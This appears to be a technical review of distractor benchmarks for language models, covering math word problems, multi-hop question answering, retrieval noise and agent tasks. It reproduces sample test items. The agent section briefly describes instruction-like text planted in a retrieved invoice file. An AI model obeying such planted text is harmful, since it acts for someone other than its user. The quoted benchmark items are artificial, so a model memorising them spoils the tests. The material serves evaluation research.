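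The topic of the added sentence affected accuracy most. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of the problems with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of those with an on-topic one. That gap of 17.6 points compares with 8.3 for role names and 4.4 for the size of the number. This fits the pattern in retrieval, where hard negatives hurt performance more than random distractors do.

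With chain-of-thought prompting, the instruction recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost to the irrelevant sentence. A mistaken assumption that every number matters therefore explains at most part of the drop, unless the instruction failed to correct that assumption. Majority voting helped more. When Shi and colleagues generated 20 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, accuracy on the distracted problems rose to 88.1%, against 96.0% on the clean ones. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the distracted problems, so the irrelevant sentence made right answers less frequent but rarely eliminated them.

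### More natural sentences

A templated sentence can look out of place in a problem. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) therefore ties its distractors to people, objects and events already in the problem. It uses three kinds: a similar quantity that belongs to someone else, another property of the same object (the weight of the apples when the question asks how many there are), and an event that ends up having no effect, such as a cancelled purchase.

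The problems are in Bangla and contain 2.7 distractors on average. Two small reasoning models from 2025, Qwen 3 4B and 8B, lost 14 to 20 points, even though their solutions to the distracted problems were almost twice as long. Because the language and number of distractors differ from GSM-IC, these drops don't show whether newer models are more or less distractible than those of 2022.

*Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProbleMathic, a set of about 2,000 problems. A language model wrote the distractors for the training problems. It had to add a quantity that was unrelated to the existing ones and had a different physical unit, and it could not add numbers about things already in the problem. People wrote the distractors for the test problems.

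Adding irrelevant facts lowered the scores of nine models from 2023 and 2024 by about 26% on average, according to the paper's abstract, although its table of results by model averages nearer 29%. The relative losses ranged from 16% (15 percentage points) for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 42% (30 points) for Qwen 1.5 72B. The test sets are small, with 60 one-step problems and 73 longer ones. Some reported scores, such as 93.75% on the one-step problems, are impossible with 60 problems, so the sets with and without irrelevant facts may not match item for item.

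The same prompts also produced a distracted version of GSM8K, on which models of those years mostly lost 2 to 6 points. Even that loss may not come from distraction, because two of the researchers graded 310 of the generated problems and found that the added text changed the correct answer in 6% and made the problem easier in 18%. If a model solves 70% of the clean problems and the answer key is wrong for 6% of the distracted ones, its score falls by about 4 points without any distraction. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes GSM-NoOp as inserting a clause that a competent reasoner should not use, but that dataset needs the same kind of check.

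### Generating the problem from a graph

The second construction avoids wrong answer keys by deciding what is irrelevant before any text exists. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used it for a test called GSM-DC. They built on iGSM, a problem generator from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. This small problem follows the structure of one of their examples, with simpler names:

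> A campus has 3 bakeries. It has 1 more café than it has bakeries. It has as many bookshops as it has bakeries, cafés and kiosks together. It has 4 times as many kiosks as cafés. How many kiosks does it have?

The bookshops are the distractor. The program gets to this text in four steps, and a fifth step scores the model's solution.

1. Draw the dependency graph. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another that is computed from it. Here the arrows run from bakeries to cafés and from cafés to kiosks. The graph has no loops, so no quantity depends on itself.

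2. Fix the solution path. The program puts the needed quantities in an order in which each comes after the ones it depends on: 3 bakeries, 3 + 1 = 4 cafés, 4 × 4 = 16 kiosks. To keep the numbers small, GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. The answer is therefore 1.

3. Attach the distractors. The program takes quantities that are not on the path and makes each one either a free-standing number or the result of a calculation from quantities already in the graph. The bookshops come to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or 3 modulo 5. New arrows may point from the path to a distractor but never back.

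4. Render the graph as text. Each relation becomes a sentence from a template, and the program shuffles the sentences and adds the question.

5. Compare the model's steps with the path. The model has to write its solution in a fixed format, so that a program can read which quantities it used and check each calculation.

The direction of the arrows in step 3 guarantees that the added facts are irrelevant. If the sentence about kiosks mentioned bookshops, the bookshops would be on the path. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *GSM-Infinite* to stretch problems to tens of thousands of tokens. They also tested a search step that passed only the most relevant-looking pieces of the prompt to Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The search step helped when the filler was generic sentences or text written by GPT-4o, but it could not separate the graph-based distractors from the facts the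 problem needed.

GSM-DC scores the steps as well as the answer. Path accuracy requires the model to use every needed quantity and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right. A model that answers 2 to the campus problem may have made a path error by multiplying the number of bakeries by 4 instead of the number of cafés (4 × 3 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5), or it may have made an arithmetic error by writing 4 × 4 = 2. A model that works out the number of bookshops and then correctly answers 1 also fails on path accuracy, so a low path score doesn't always mean that the distractor changed the answer.

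Another reason final answers are a weak measure here is that only five are possible. Always guessing 0 scores around 32% on similar problems modulo 5, according to Ye and colleagues.

### How errors grow with distractors and depth

Yang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors. The prompt included five worked examples and a description of how the quantities depend on each other. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta (2025) fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of GPT-4.1 (2025) fell from 26% to 2%. Both lost 24 points, but GPT-4.1 lost a much larger share of its score. The comparison starts at one distractor, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding the first.

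Yang and colleagues report that the decline is steeper for longer solutions, and describe the error rate $E$ with $m$ distractors and $rs$ steps as roughly

$$E(m; rs) \propto m^{\delta(rs)}.$$

For Grok-3-Beta, the reported exponent $\delta$ is about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The second figure doesn't fit the accuracies above. With an exponent of 0.49, going from 1 to 15 distractors would multiply the error rate by 3.8, which would take it past 100% at five steps. The measured error rate rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Using the measured accuracies is safer than extrapolating from the formula.

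Most of the errors that Yang and colleagues could break down were path errors. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small 2024 model, on clean problems and tested it on distracted ones of up to 15 steps. It chose the right path in 41.3% of the problems, and in 35.9% of them it also got the arithmetic right. So 59% of its solutions took a wrong path, and about 13% of those on the right path contained an arithmetic error. After training on distracted problems, only 2% of right-path solutions contained one. Yang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts also disturb the arithmetic. That may be so, but the two rounds of training could also have taught arithmetic unequally well. Counting the same model's arithmetic errors on clean and distracted versions of the same problems would be a better test.

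Checking only final answers can miss path errors. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations, all with valid solutions. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. About half of these solutions used the wrong quantity in some step, most of the rest broke the required format, and none failed because of an arithmetic error.

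### Training on distracted problems

Programs can produce any number of problems with irrelevant facts, so an obvious remedy is to train models on them. Anantheswaran and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. On test problems with irrelevant facts, models trained on such problems scored about 8 points higher than models trained on clean ones. But the largest model, Llama 2 13B, did slightly worse on one-step problems with irrelevant facts after this training (60.7%) than after training on clean problems (62.3%).

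Yang and colleagues varied how heavily the training problems were distracted. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, and obtained these step accuracies, in percent:

| Distractors in training | Clean test, up to 15 steps | Distracted test, up to 15 steps | Distracted test, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
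| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

On problems of the lengths seen in training, training with hard distractors reduced the drop in accuracy from 46 points to about 4, without lowering accuracy on clean problems. On longer problems, models trained with light or medium distractors did worse than the model trained on clean problems, and even the model trained with hard distractors failed more than four problems in five. Adding a second model that scored each partial solution, so that the search could discard bad ones early, raised the hard-distractor model's accuracy on these longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

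The labels "light" and "hard" refer to different numbers of distractors at different path lengths, because Yang and colleagues capped the size of the graph and a longer path leaves less room for distractors. At two steps, "hard" means five or more distractors. At 16 steps, "hard" means two or more and "light" means none.

In this experiment, the problems "outside the training distribution" are longer but made from the same kinds of sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to ignore irrelevant facts in general. Jia and Liang's results give a reason to doubt that it did, because their retrained system failed once they moved the added sentence. A better test would use distractors from a different source, as *Seirênes* (2026) does. It trains models by self-play against changing distractions, and its evaluation includes school math and multiple-choice questions with distractors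 written by Gemini 3 Flash.

Changing the format of the solution can make a model less affected by irrelevant facts, even without training it on problems that contain them. Al Nazi and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, write its solution as a graph and mark each quantity as needed or not. Adding irrelevant facts then lowered its scores on the two sets of Bangla problems by about 13 points, compared with 22.5 and 23.6 points when it used an ordinary chain of thought. Training the model on the graph format raised its scores both with and without irrelevant facts but left the drops about the same (14.4 and 12.0 points), so the smaller drop seems to come from the format itself.

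### Naturalness against a guarantee

Adding a sentence keeps the original problem and its ordinary English, so the result is more relevant to the invoices and reports that people give to models. But somebody has to check each item, because even a 2% error rate in the answer key matters if the drop in accuracy is only a few points. Al Nazi and colleagues checked theirs with GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker, and kept 3,685 of 3,750 problems.

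Building a problem from a graph guarantees that the distractors are irrelevant, and the tester can set their number and the length of the solution separately. But people don't normally describe campuses this way, and arithmetic modulo 5 adds another difficulty. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, followed the correct path but then computed 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4. A low score on such problems may be weak evidence of distraction unless the same model does well on the versions without distractors.

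The guarantee can also fail if the generator doesn't account for totals. The bookshops are irrelevant to the number of kiosks, but if the question were how many businesses the campus has, every new kind of shop would change the answer. The graph has to include an arrow from each kind of shop to the total, even though no sentence in the problem states that relationship.

A graph also lets the tester change the question while keeping the text. If the campus problem asks for the number of cafés, the kiosks become irrelevant too, and the program can detect this from the graph. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never computed unneeded quantities, and took this as a sign of planning. In iGSM's standard problems, however, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain, so a model could simply compute towards the end. When Puduppully and colleagues moved the question to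 another quantity in problems with many unneeded facts, the share of correct solutions that contained unneeded steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of these steps led towards the quantity in the original question. Models trained on solutions that computed every quantity also continued to compute nearly all of them. A tester who wants to know whether a model selects facts to suit the question should therefore ask several questions about the same text.

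## Building multi-hop questions with distracting passages

A multi-hop question should require the model to combine facts from two or more passages. Each step from one fact to the next is called a hop.

> Question: Who made the 2003 remake of the overhead-view car combat game that Bally Midway developed in 1983?
>
> Passage A: Adam Dawes created Highway Pursuit, a remake of Spy Hunter.
>
> Passage B: Bally Midway developed Spy Hunter, an overhead-view car combat game that reached arcades in 1983.
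>
> Distractor C: Atari developed Road Blaster, a car combat game, in 1983.
>
> Distractor D: Jonathan Fields made the 2003 remake of Road Blaster.

The answer is Adam Dawes, and Spy Hunter is the bridge entity that links passages A and B. The distractors form a chain with the same structure that leads to Jonathan Fields, but the developer in that chain is Atari, not Bally Midway. A model that combines A and B can therefore rule out Fields, while one that only looks for someone who remade a game could give either name. Without the distractors, that shortcut would have produced the right answer. The example is shortened from *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* by Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024). GPT-4 answered Adam Dawes from the original passages and Jonathan Fields when the distractors were added.

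When a program generates an arithmetic problem from a graph, the graph records which facts the answer depends on. Ordinary passages come with no such record, and a question that seems to require two hops often requires only one.

### Weak distractors in HotpotQA

HotpotQA, released in 2018, has about 113,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. In its usual form, each question comes with the two paragraphs its writer worked from, called the gold paragraphs, and eight distractors that a word-based search picked for their similarity to the question. The writers never saw the distractors, so they couldn't check whether answering the question still required both gold paragraphs.

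Questions written to require several paragraphs can often be answered from one. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the one that looks most likely to contain it. The model can't combine paragraphs, yet it scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system of the time. It still scored 52.1 when they cut each question down to five words, starting from "who", "what" or another question word. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group still scored 82.1 with one of the gold paragraphs missing.

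Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 did not, because the distractors were too weak. For example, one question asks which government position the actress from a certain film held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held any. In 26, the question gave more clues than necessary, so a reader could ignore some of them, and 8 needed only one fact. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. Better distractors could fix the 35 questions with weak distractors, but not the 26 or the 8, because the problem is in the questions themselves.

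Even the 35 questions are hard to fix. Min and colleagues took 50 search results for each question and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most convincing. These distractors lowered the model's score from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on similar ones raised it to 60.1. A model that can't combine paragraphs was again answering most of the questions, so the new distractors had lowered the original model's score without making the questions multi-hop.

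Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions and wrote distractors to block it. One question asks where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services and the answer is Mumbai, but only one paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a model can skip the singer. Their procedure, AddDoc, does the following:

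1. It copies the paragraph about Tata and changes Mumbai to Delhi. The copy now contradicts the original.
2. To remove the contradiction, it replaces the company's name with a random article title, here Valencia Street Circuit. The paragraph now describes an IT company of that name in Delhi.
3. It adds a real paragraph that mentions the same title, because otherwise a model could learn to ignore any title that occurs only once.

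When four such copies were added for each paragraph that held the answer, a standard model of the time answered 26.7% of the questions exactly right, down from 42.3%. In 96.3% of the failures, its answer included text from an added paragraph, which is strong evidence that the model was using the shortcut. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered questions and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

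The result did not hold for language models. When Bhuiya and colleagues tested models on 2,000 of the AddDoc questions, Llama 2 13B scored 51.7 F1 with the added paragraphs and 50.3 without them, and Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B did not score lower with them either. The researchers suggest that these 2023 models rely less on matching words than earlier models. The AddDoc paragraphs are also unconnected to the rest of the prompt, and a detail such as an IT company called Valencia Street Circuit is easy to dismiss. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the models combined the two gold paragraphs.

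### Building connected questions

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) first builds questions that require both hops, then adds distractors. It starts from single-hop questions in five existing datasets and joins two when the answer to one appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

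They explain the aim with a calculation in which a model gets each hop right with probability $p$ and can guess the last answer without the earlier hops with probability $r$. Working through all $k$ hops succeeds with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and four hops, this is about 0.66, so a model that can guess the last answer 70% of the time does better by skipping the first three. The builder therefore wants $r < p^k$, which is harder to achieve for questions with more hops.

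To get there, Trivedi and colleagues filter the pairs. For a two-hop question made of $q_1$ (answer $a_1$) and $q_2$ (answer $a_2$), with passages $C$, they require a strong question-answering model $M$ to fail twice:

$$M(q_2 \text{ with } a_1 \text{ hidden};\, C) \neq a_2 \quad\text{and}\quad M(q_1;\, \text{no passages}) \neq a_1.$$

In the example, the model must fail to name Pohamba when the question is only "Who succeeded ___?", and it must fail to name the first president from memory. Because answers can be partly right, the model counts as failing when its F1 score is below a threshold. Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions passed this test, compared with 74.5% of the first ones. Trivedi and colleagues then linked the remaining pairs into questions of up to four hops, and crowdworkers wrote them as natural sentences.

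They also chose the distractors more carefully. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. They found the irrelevant ones by deleting the intermediate answers from the single-hop questions and using what remained to search only paragraphs that answer some other single-hop question. A model that saw the paragraphs but not the question could pick out the needed ones with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, presumably because the distractors were recognizably different from the needed paragraphs. It scored 0 when the distractors came from the restricted pool.

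A model limited to one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 on *MuSiQue*, against 64.8 on HotpotQA. Without the filter it would have scored 59.2 on *MuSiQue*, so the filter accounts for most of the difference. The model still got some answers at least partly right, and when Trivedi and colleagues checked the finished questions with newly trained models, about a fifth of the second hops no longer passed.

Which questions the filter removes also depends on the model used to apply it. Trivedi and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, and any frontier model can probably name the first president of Namibia from memory. Anyone testing a model with *MuSiQue* today should at least repeat the no-passage check on that model.

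### Plausible alternative chains

Bhuiya and colleagues wanted distractors that would mislead a model even if it did more than match words, so they wrote complete chains like the one about Road Blaster. Another of their questions asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The real chain runs from the team to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée to its capacity. They made the false chain in four steps:

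1. Split the question into its two hops, using sub-questions that people had already checked.
2. Find a detail that can change without making the question meaningless, and replace it. Here "home games" becomes "playoff games". A small language model proposes ordinary words, and GPT-4 invents names.
3. Have GPT-4 invent an answer to the altered first hop (the Maple Leaf Arena) and write an encyclopedia-style paragraph that states it.
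4. Put the invented answer into the second hop and have GPT-4 write another paragraph, which gives the arena 4,500 places.

Each new paragraph replaces one of HotpotQA's own distractors, so the prompt still has ten paragraphs and the drop can't come from adding more. These are the F1 scores with two or four of the new paragraphs. The clean scores differ between the two halves because each half uses different questions.

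| Model | Clean | Two fake paragraphs | Drop | Clean | Four fake paragraphs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 47.6 | 36.5 | 11.1 | 40.9 | 26.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.1 | 53.9 | 12.1 | 72.7 | 51.3 | 21.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.9 | 50.1 | 17.7 | 68.7 | 43.4 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 20.6 | 78.5 | 43.1 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 7.2 | 91.1 | 77.0 | 14.1 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 45% is the relative drop in GPT-3.5's performance with four paragraphs. GPT-4's performance dropped much less, but GPT-4 had written the distractors and was tested on only 250 questions.

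Bhuiya and colleagues tested whether the models followed the false chain from start to finish by taking the fake paragraphs from different chains, so that they no longer connected. The drop shrank for three of the four models they compared, most clearly for Llama 2 13B (from 15.2 to 7.0 points), but it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 (from 23.8 to 25.2). A connected chain seems to make the drop larger for some models, but much of the drop comes from having similar paragraphs in the prompt at all. This is a weaker finding than showing that models fail to combine facts.

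The newest version of this test is *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), which is built from *MuSiQue*. The models tested include some from 2025 that reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. To build the test, a language model replaces the intermediate and final answers with invented ones and rewrites the passages to match, so that the tested models can't answer from memory. It then writes one false chain for each hop, each leaving the correct path at a different point. In the question about the car game, one chain might branch off at the game and another at the remake.

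Yun and colleagues added the changes one at a time for two models. These are the percentages of answers that matched the key exactly:

| Passages in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the needed passages, with real facts | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| The same passages with invented facts | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.1 points to the false chains and 8.2 to the invented facts. Treating the whole difference between its *MuSiQue* and *CRiT-QA* scores as distraction would therefore overstate the effect several times over. Yun and colleagues attribute the loss from invented facts to the difficulty of overriding memory. Mistakes in the automatic rewriting could also contribute, and human scores on the rewritten questions would help separate the two causes.

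Even the 3.1-point drop is uncertain. The paper's main comparison gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3% in the same full setting, and the results by number of hops agree with that lower figure. If that figure is right, the false chains lowered the model's score by 6.6 points. Either drop is far smaller than the 51 points the same model lost to hard negatives on multi-document questions in the tests by Lee and colleagues. How robust a reasoning model looks on questions of the same general type can therefore depend on who wrote the distractors.

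### Distracting passages from search systems

A builder can also take distractors from a search engine instead of writing them. To choose among them, it helps to know how distracting each one is. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give the model a question $q$ and a single irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it fails to do so:

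$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

A score near 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer when given a passage that can't help. It may be answering from memory rather than from the passage, so Amiraz and colleagues use the score only to rank passages for the same question. Calculating the score requires token probabilities. Without them, a tester could estimate the score by running the prompt many times and counting how often the model tries to answer.

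The score also predicts how much a distracting passage lowers accuracy when the gold passage is present. Given only the gold passage, seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters correctly answered 78.5% to 84.1% of questions from Google searches. Adding a passage with a score above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and by up to 11.5 points for the others. Adding a passage with a score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

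The irrelevant results that a search engine ranked highest were the most distracting, and a second ranking step made the top results more distracting still. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that searching by meaning produces harder distractors than searching by words. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write four kinds of passage: on a related topic, about a hypothetical situation, denying a wrong answer, and presenting a wrong answer as uncertain. For about 48% of questions, one of these passages or a result from a modified search was more distracting than the result from the best standard search. Passages that presented a wrong answer as uncertain were the most distracting kind on average, and those on a related topic were the least.

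In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A written distractor describes the song's first appearance in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception, but Falcon 3 3B still gave that film as its answer. The passage scored 1.00 for this model and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Models ranked passages in much the same order, but a passage that is hard for a small model may barely affect a large one, so testers should measure the scores on the model they are testing.

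### When random passages seem to help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of irrelevant passages, hard negatives from a search engine and random passages. The hard negatives lowered accuracy, as expected, but the random passages raised it by up to 35%. The study used small models, compressed to save memory, and cut off every answer after 15 tokens.

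In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and then looked for its cause. In the original setup, Llama 2 7B answered 56.5% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 58.7% with 14 random passages before it. When the gold passage came first, far from the question, the same number of random passages cut accuracy to 35.5%.

With the original prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 14.6% of questions correctly from the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. In the gold-only condition, 73.6% of its answers contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, and nearly all of those were wrong. The random passages helped mostly by stopping the model from producing placeholders. Once Mazuryk and colleagues used the model's proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the instruction to write NO-RES when no document held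 the answer, it scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages. Llama 2 7B no longer benefited from random passages either. Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 had not benefited even with the original prompt.

Random passages did help slightly in one case, raising Qwen2.5 7B's score from 76.1% to 78.4% with a differently worded prompt. They may therefore help occasionally, but most of the original effect came from a broken clean version. A tester who sees a distractor improve the score should read the model's answers to the clean version before looking for a deeper explanation.

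### Checks before using the questions

The failures above suggest five checks, and a builder can run the first three automatically.

1. Ask the question without any passages. If the model answers correctly, it doesn't need the text, and a distractor that leaves the answer unchanged proves little. Yun and colleagues give the example of a question about who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, which a language model answered with no passages at all. For their own invented facts, the score without passages was 0.

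2. Take away one needed passage at a time. The model should now fail or decline to answer. One HotpotQA question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as director, and a single paragraph mentions both the debut and the producers. Jiang and Bansal point out that no distractor can repair such a question without contradicting the real answer, so the builder has to drop it. Trivedi and colleagues turn this check into a test of its own by pairing each question with an unanswerable copy and giving credit only if the model recognizes which is which. Their one-paragraph model then fell from 35.7 to 2.3.

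3. Ask each hop separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) did this for HotpotQA and found that leading systems missed many of the sub-questions behind answers they got right. Bhuiya and colleagues saw the same in about a fifth of Llama 2 13B's correct answers, which suggests shortcuts. On another 25% of all questions, the model got both hops right but the full question wrong. Those failures occurred without any of the new distractors, so a builder should count them before blaming distraction.

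4. For every distractor chain, write down the fact that breaks it. For Road Blaster this is easy: the developer is Atari. The Maple Leaf Arena is more doubtful, because hockey teams usually play some of their playoff games at home, and a careful reader might count it as a second home arena. Of the 132 items that Bhuiya and colleagues made by changing ordinary words, they found contradictions in 13 and threw them out. Automatic filters help only partly. Amiraz and colleagues remove any passage that contains or implies the known answer, but a passage that supports a different valid answer would get through.

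5. Give both versions to people who haven't seen the answer key. Bhuiya and colleagues showed five people the relevant sentences for 49 distracted questions, with four or five options each. They averaged 70.6%, and at least one person got 95.9% of the questions right. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the distractors don't trouble people, but nobody answered the clean versions, so the study can't show how many of the errors the distractors caused.

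## Testing long reasoning and agents with irrelevant inputs

Suppose a company asks an agent to add up a customer's unpaid invoices and email the total. The agent's file search also returns an invoice that the customer has already paid, and the agent copies it into a table with the others. It then calculates the total from the table, which doesn't show that the invoice was paid, and emails the wrong amount. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this history error accumulation. A long chain of thought carries the same risk because the model's earlier sentences become part of the text it continues.

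Mistakes of this kind tend to persist. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Part of that ratio may come from hard tasks, where agents make mistakes at many steps whether or not one causes the next. The study didn't add distractors, so it doesn't measure how often irrelevant text causes mistakes.

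Recovery from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. The software agents rarely noticed their mistakes but often recovered, because the environment's responses exposed the problem. The computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but did not recover. A distractor will therefore probably do less damage in an environment that reports errors, such as one that warns the agent when it adds an invoice that has already been paid.

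The timing of the mistake may matter too. In the predictable simulated environments of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors, while agents that looked several steps ahead recovered from errors at any point. A tester should vary the step at which the distractor arrives and log the first step where the agent uses it. The tester can't tell from the final total alone whether the agent ignored the paid invoice or added it and corrected the table later.

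### Irrelevant, misleading and instruction-like text

An agent's search results can contain several kinds of distractor, and the right way to handle them differs.

| Kind of text | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The office holiday calendar | Leave it out |
| Misleading | Marlow's paid invoice | Read it, see that Marlow has paid, and exclude it |
| Instruction-like | A note in an invoice file asking for all amounts in French | Treat the note as part of the file, because the user didn't write it |

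The holiday calendar is a random distractor, and the paid invoice is a hard negative. The note is a different problem because it gives no wrong information, and the model only has to recognize that the note isn't addressed to the agent. Ignoring such notes isn't always right. If the user asks for a translation of the file, the output should include the translated note.

If a faulty database returns an invoice with the wrong amount, the error changes the evidence and the agent may have no way to reach the correct total, so the invoice doesn't count as a distractor.

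### Longer reasoning on easy questions

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers let users choose how long. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. This is the style of their main one:

> You have a cat and a dog. With a probability of 46%, the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. Calculate how many animals you have.

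The answer is always 2. They made 2,500 questions with misleading mathematics like this and 2,500 with snippets of Python code that suggest another way of counting. Each question has one to five distractors. They varied the length of the reasoning in three ways:

- In the controlled set-up, the prompt gives a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and insists that the model use all of it. For OpenAI's o-series models they used the built-in low, medium and high settings.
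- In the natural set-up, the prompt only asks the model to think step by step. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the longest.
- In the cautioned set-up, the prompt gives a budget but adds that the model need not use it all.

The controlled set-up varies reasoning length directly, although telling the model to use thousands of tokens may itself suggest that the question is harder than it looks. The natural set-up gives no such instruction, but it shows only a correlation between length and accuracy, since a model confused by the distractor probably writes more. Lee and colleagues found evidence of this. Distractors that were more similar to the question went with lower accuracy and longer reasoning, whereas longer distractors did not produce longer answers.

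On the misleading mathematics, the nine models (all from 2025) changed as follows when they reasoned for longer:

| Model | Controlled | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Worse | Worse |
| OpenAI o3-mini and o3 | Near-perfect throughout | Near-perfect, with a slight decline for o3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Better with several distractors | Worse with several distractors |
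| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Better | Worse |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Much worse |

Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural set-up with five distractors. But only the Claude models got worse when the testers set the reasoning length, and that test gives stronger evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors. The Claude models also got worse in the cautioned set-up, so the instruction to use every token can't fully explain the decline.

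A model whose accuracy falls with longer reasoning can still outperform models that improve. With the Python distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% as it reasoned for longer. The o-series models improved but remained less accurate than Claude Opus 4 was after its decline.

When Gema and colleagues replaced the mathematics and code with remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy, counting stayed near perfect at every reasoning length in the controlled set-up, and the largest fall was about 2 points. One of these remarks even gave a wrong answer, stating that 90% of models agree with the user that there are 4 items. Evidently, neither long reasoning alone nor the mere presence of an irrelevant sentence spoils the counting. The distractor apparently has to look like something to calculate with. This comparison also partly makes up for the lack of a clean version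 of the two main counting sets, in which every question contains a distractor.

Longer reasoning also did not lower accuracy on the hardest kind of GSM-IC school problems. The models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on those problems, so they had less opportunity to go wrong.

In another variant, the question resembles a famous puzzle. It describes a room in which two people probably share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy in the controlled set-up, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognize, so the models were less likely to apply its memorized solution. If so, the version without distractors was already misleading, and a tester who used it as a clean baseline would conclude that distractors help.

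Two other tasks are weaker tests of distraction than they seem. In the first, models predicted students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time had by far the strongest correlation with grades (0.73), but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. The errors of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also grew with longer reasoning. Giving the models 8 or 16 example students largely stopped this, except for o3-mini. Without examples, though, a model has no evidence that sleep matters little in this dataset, so the task tests its prior assumptions as much as its resistance to irrelevant facts.

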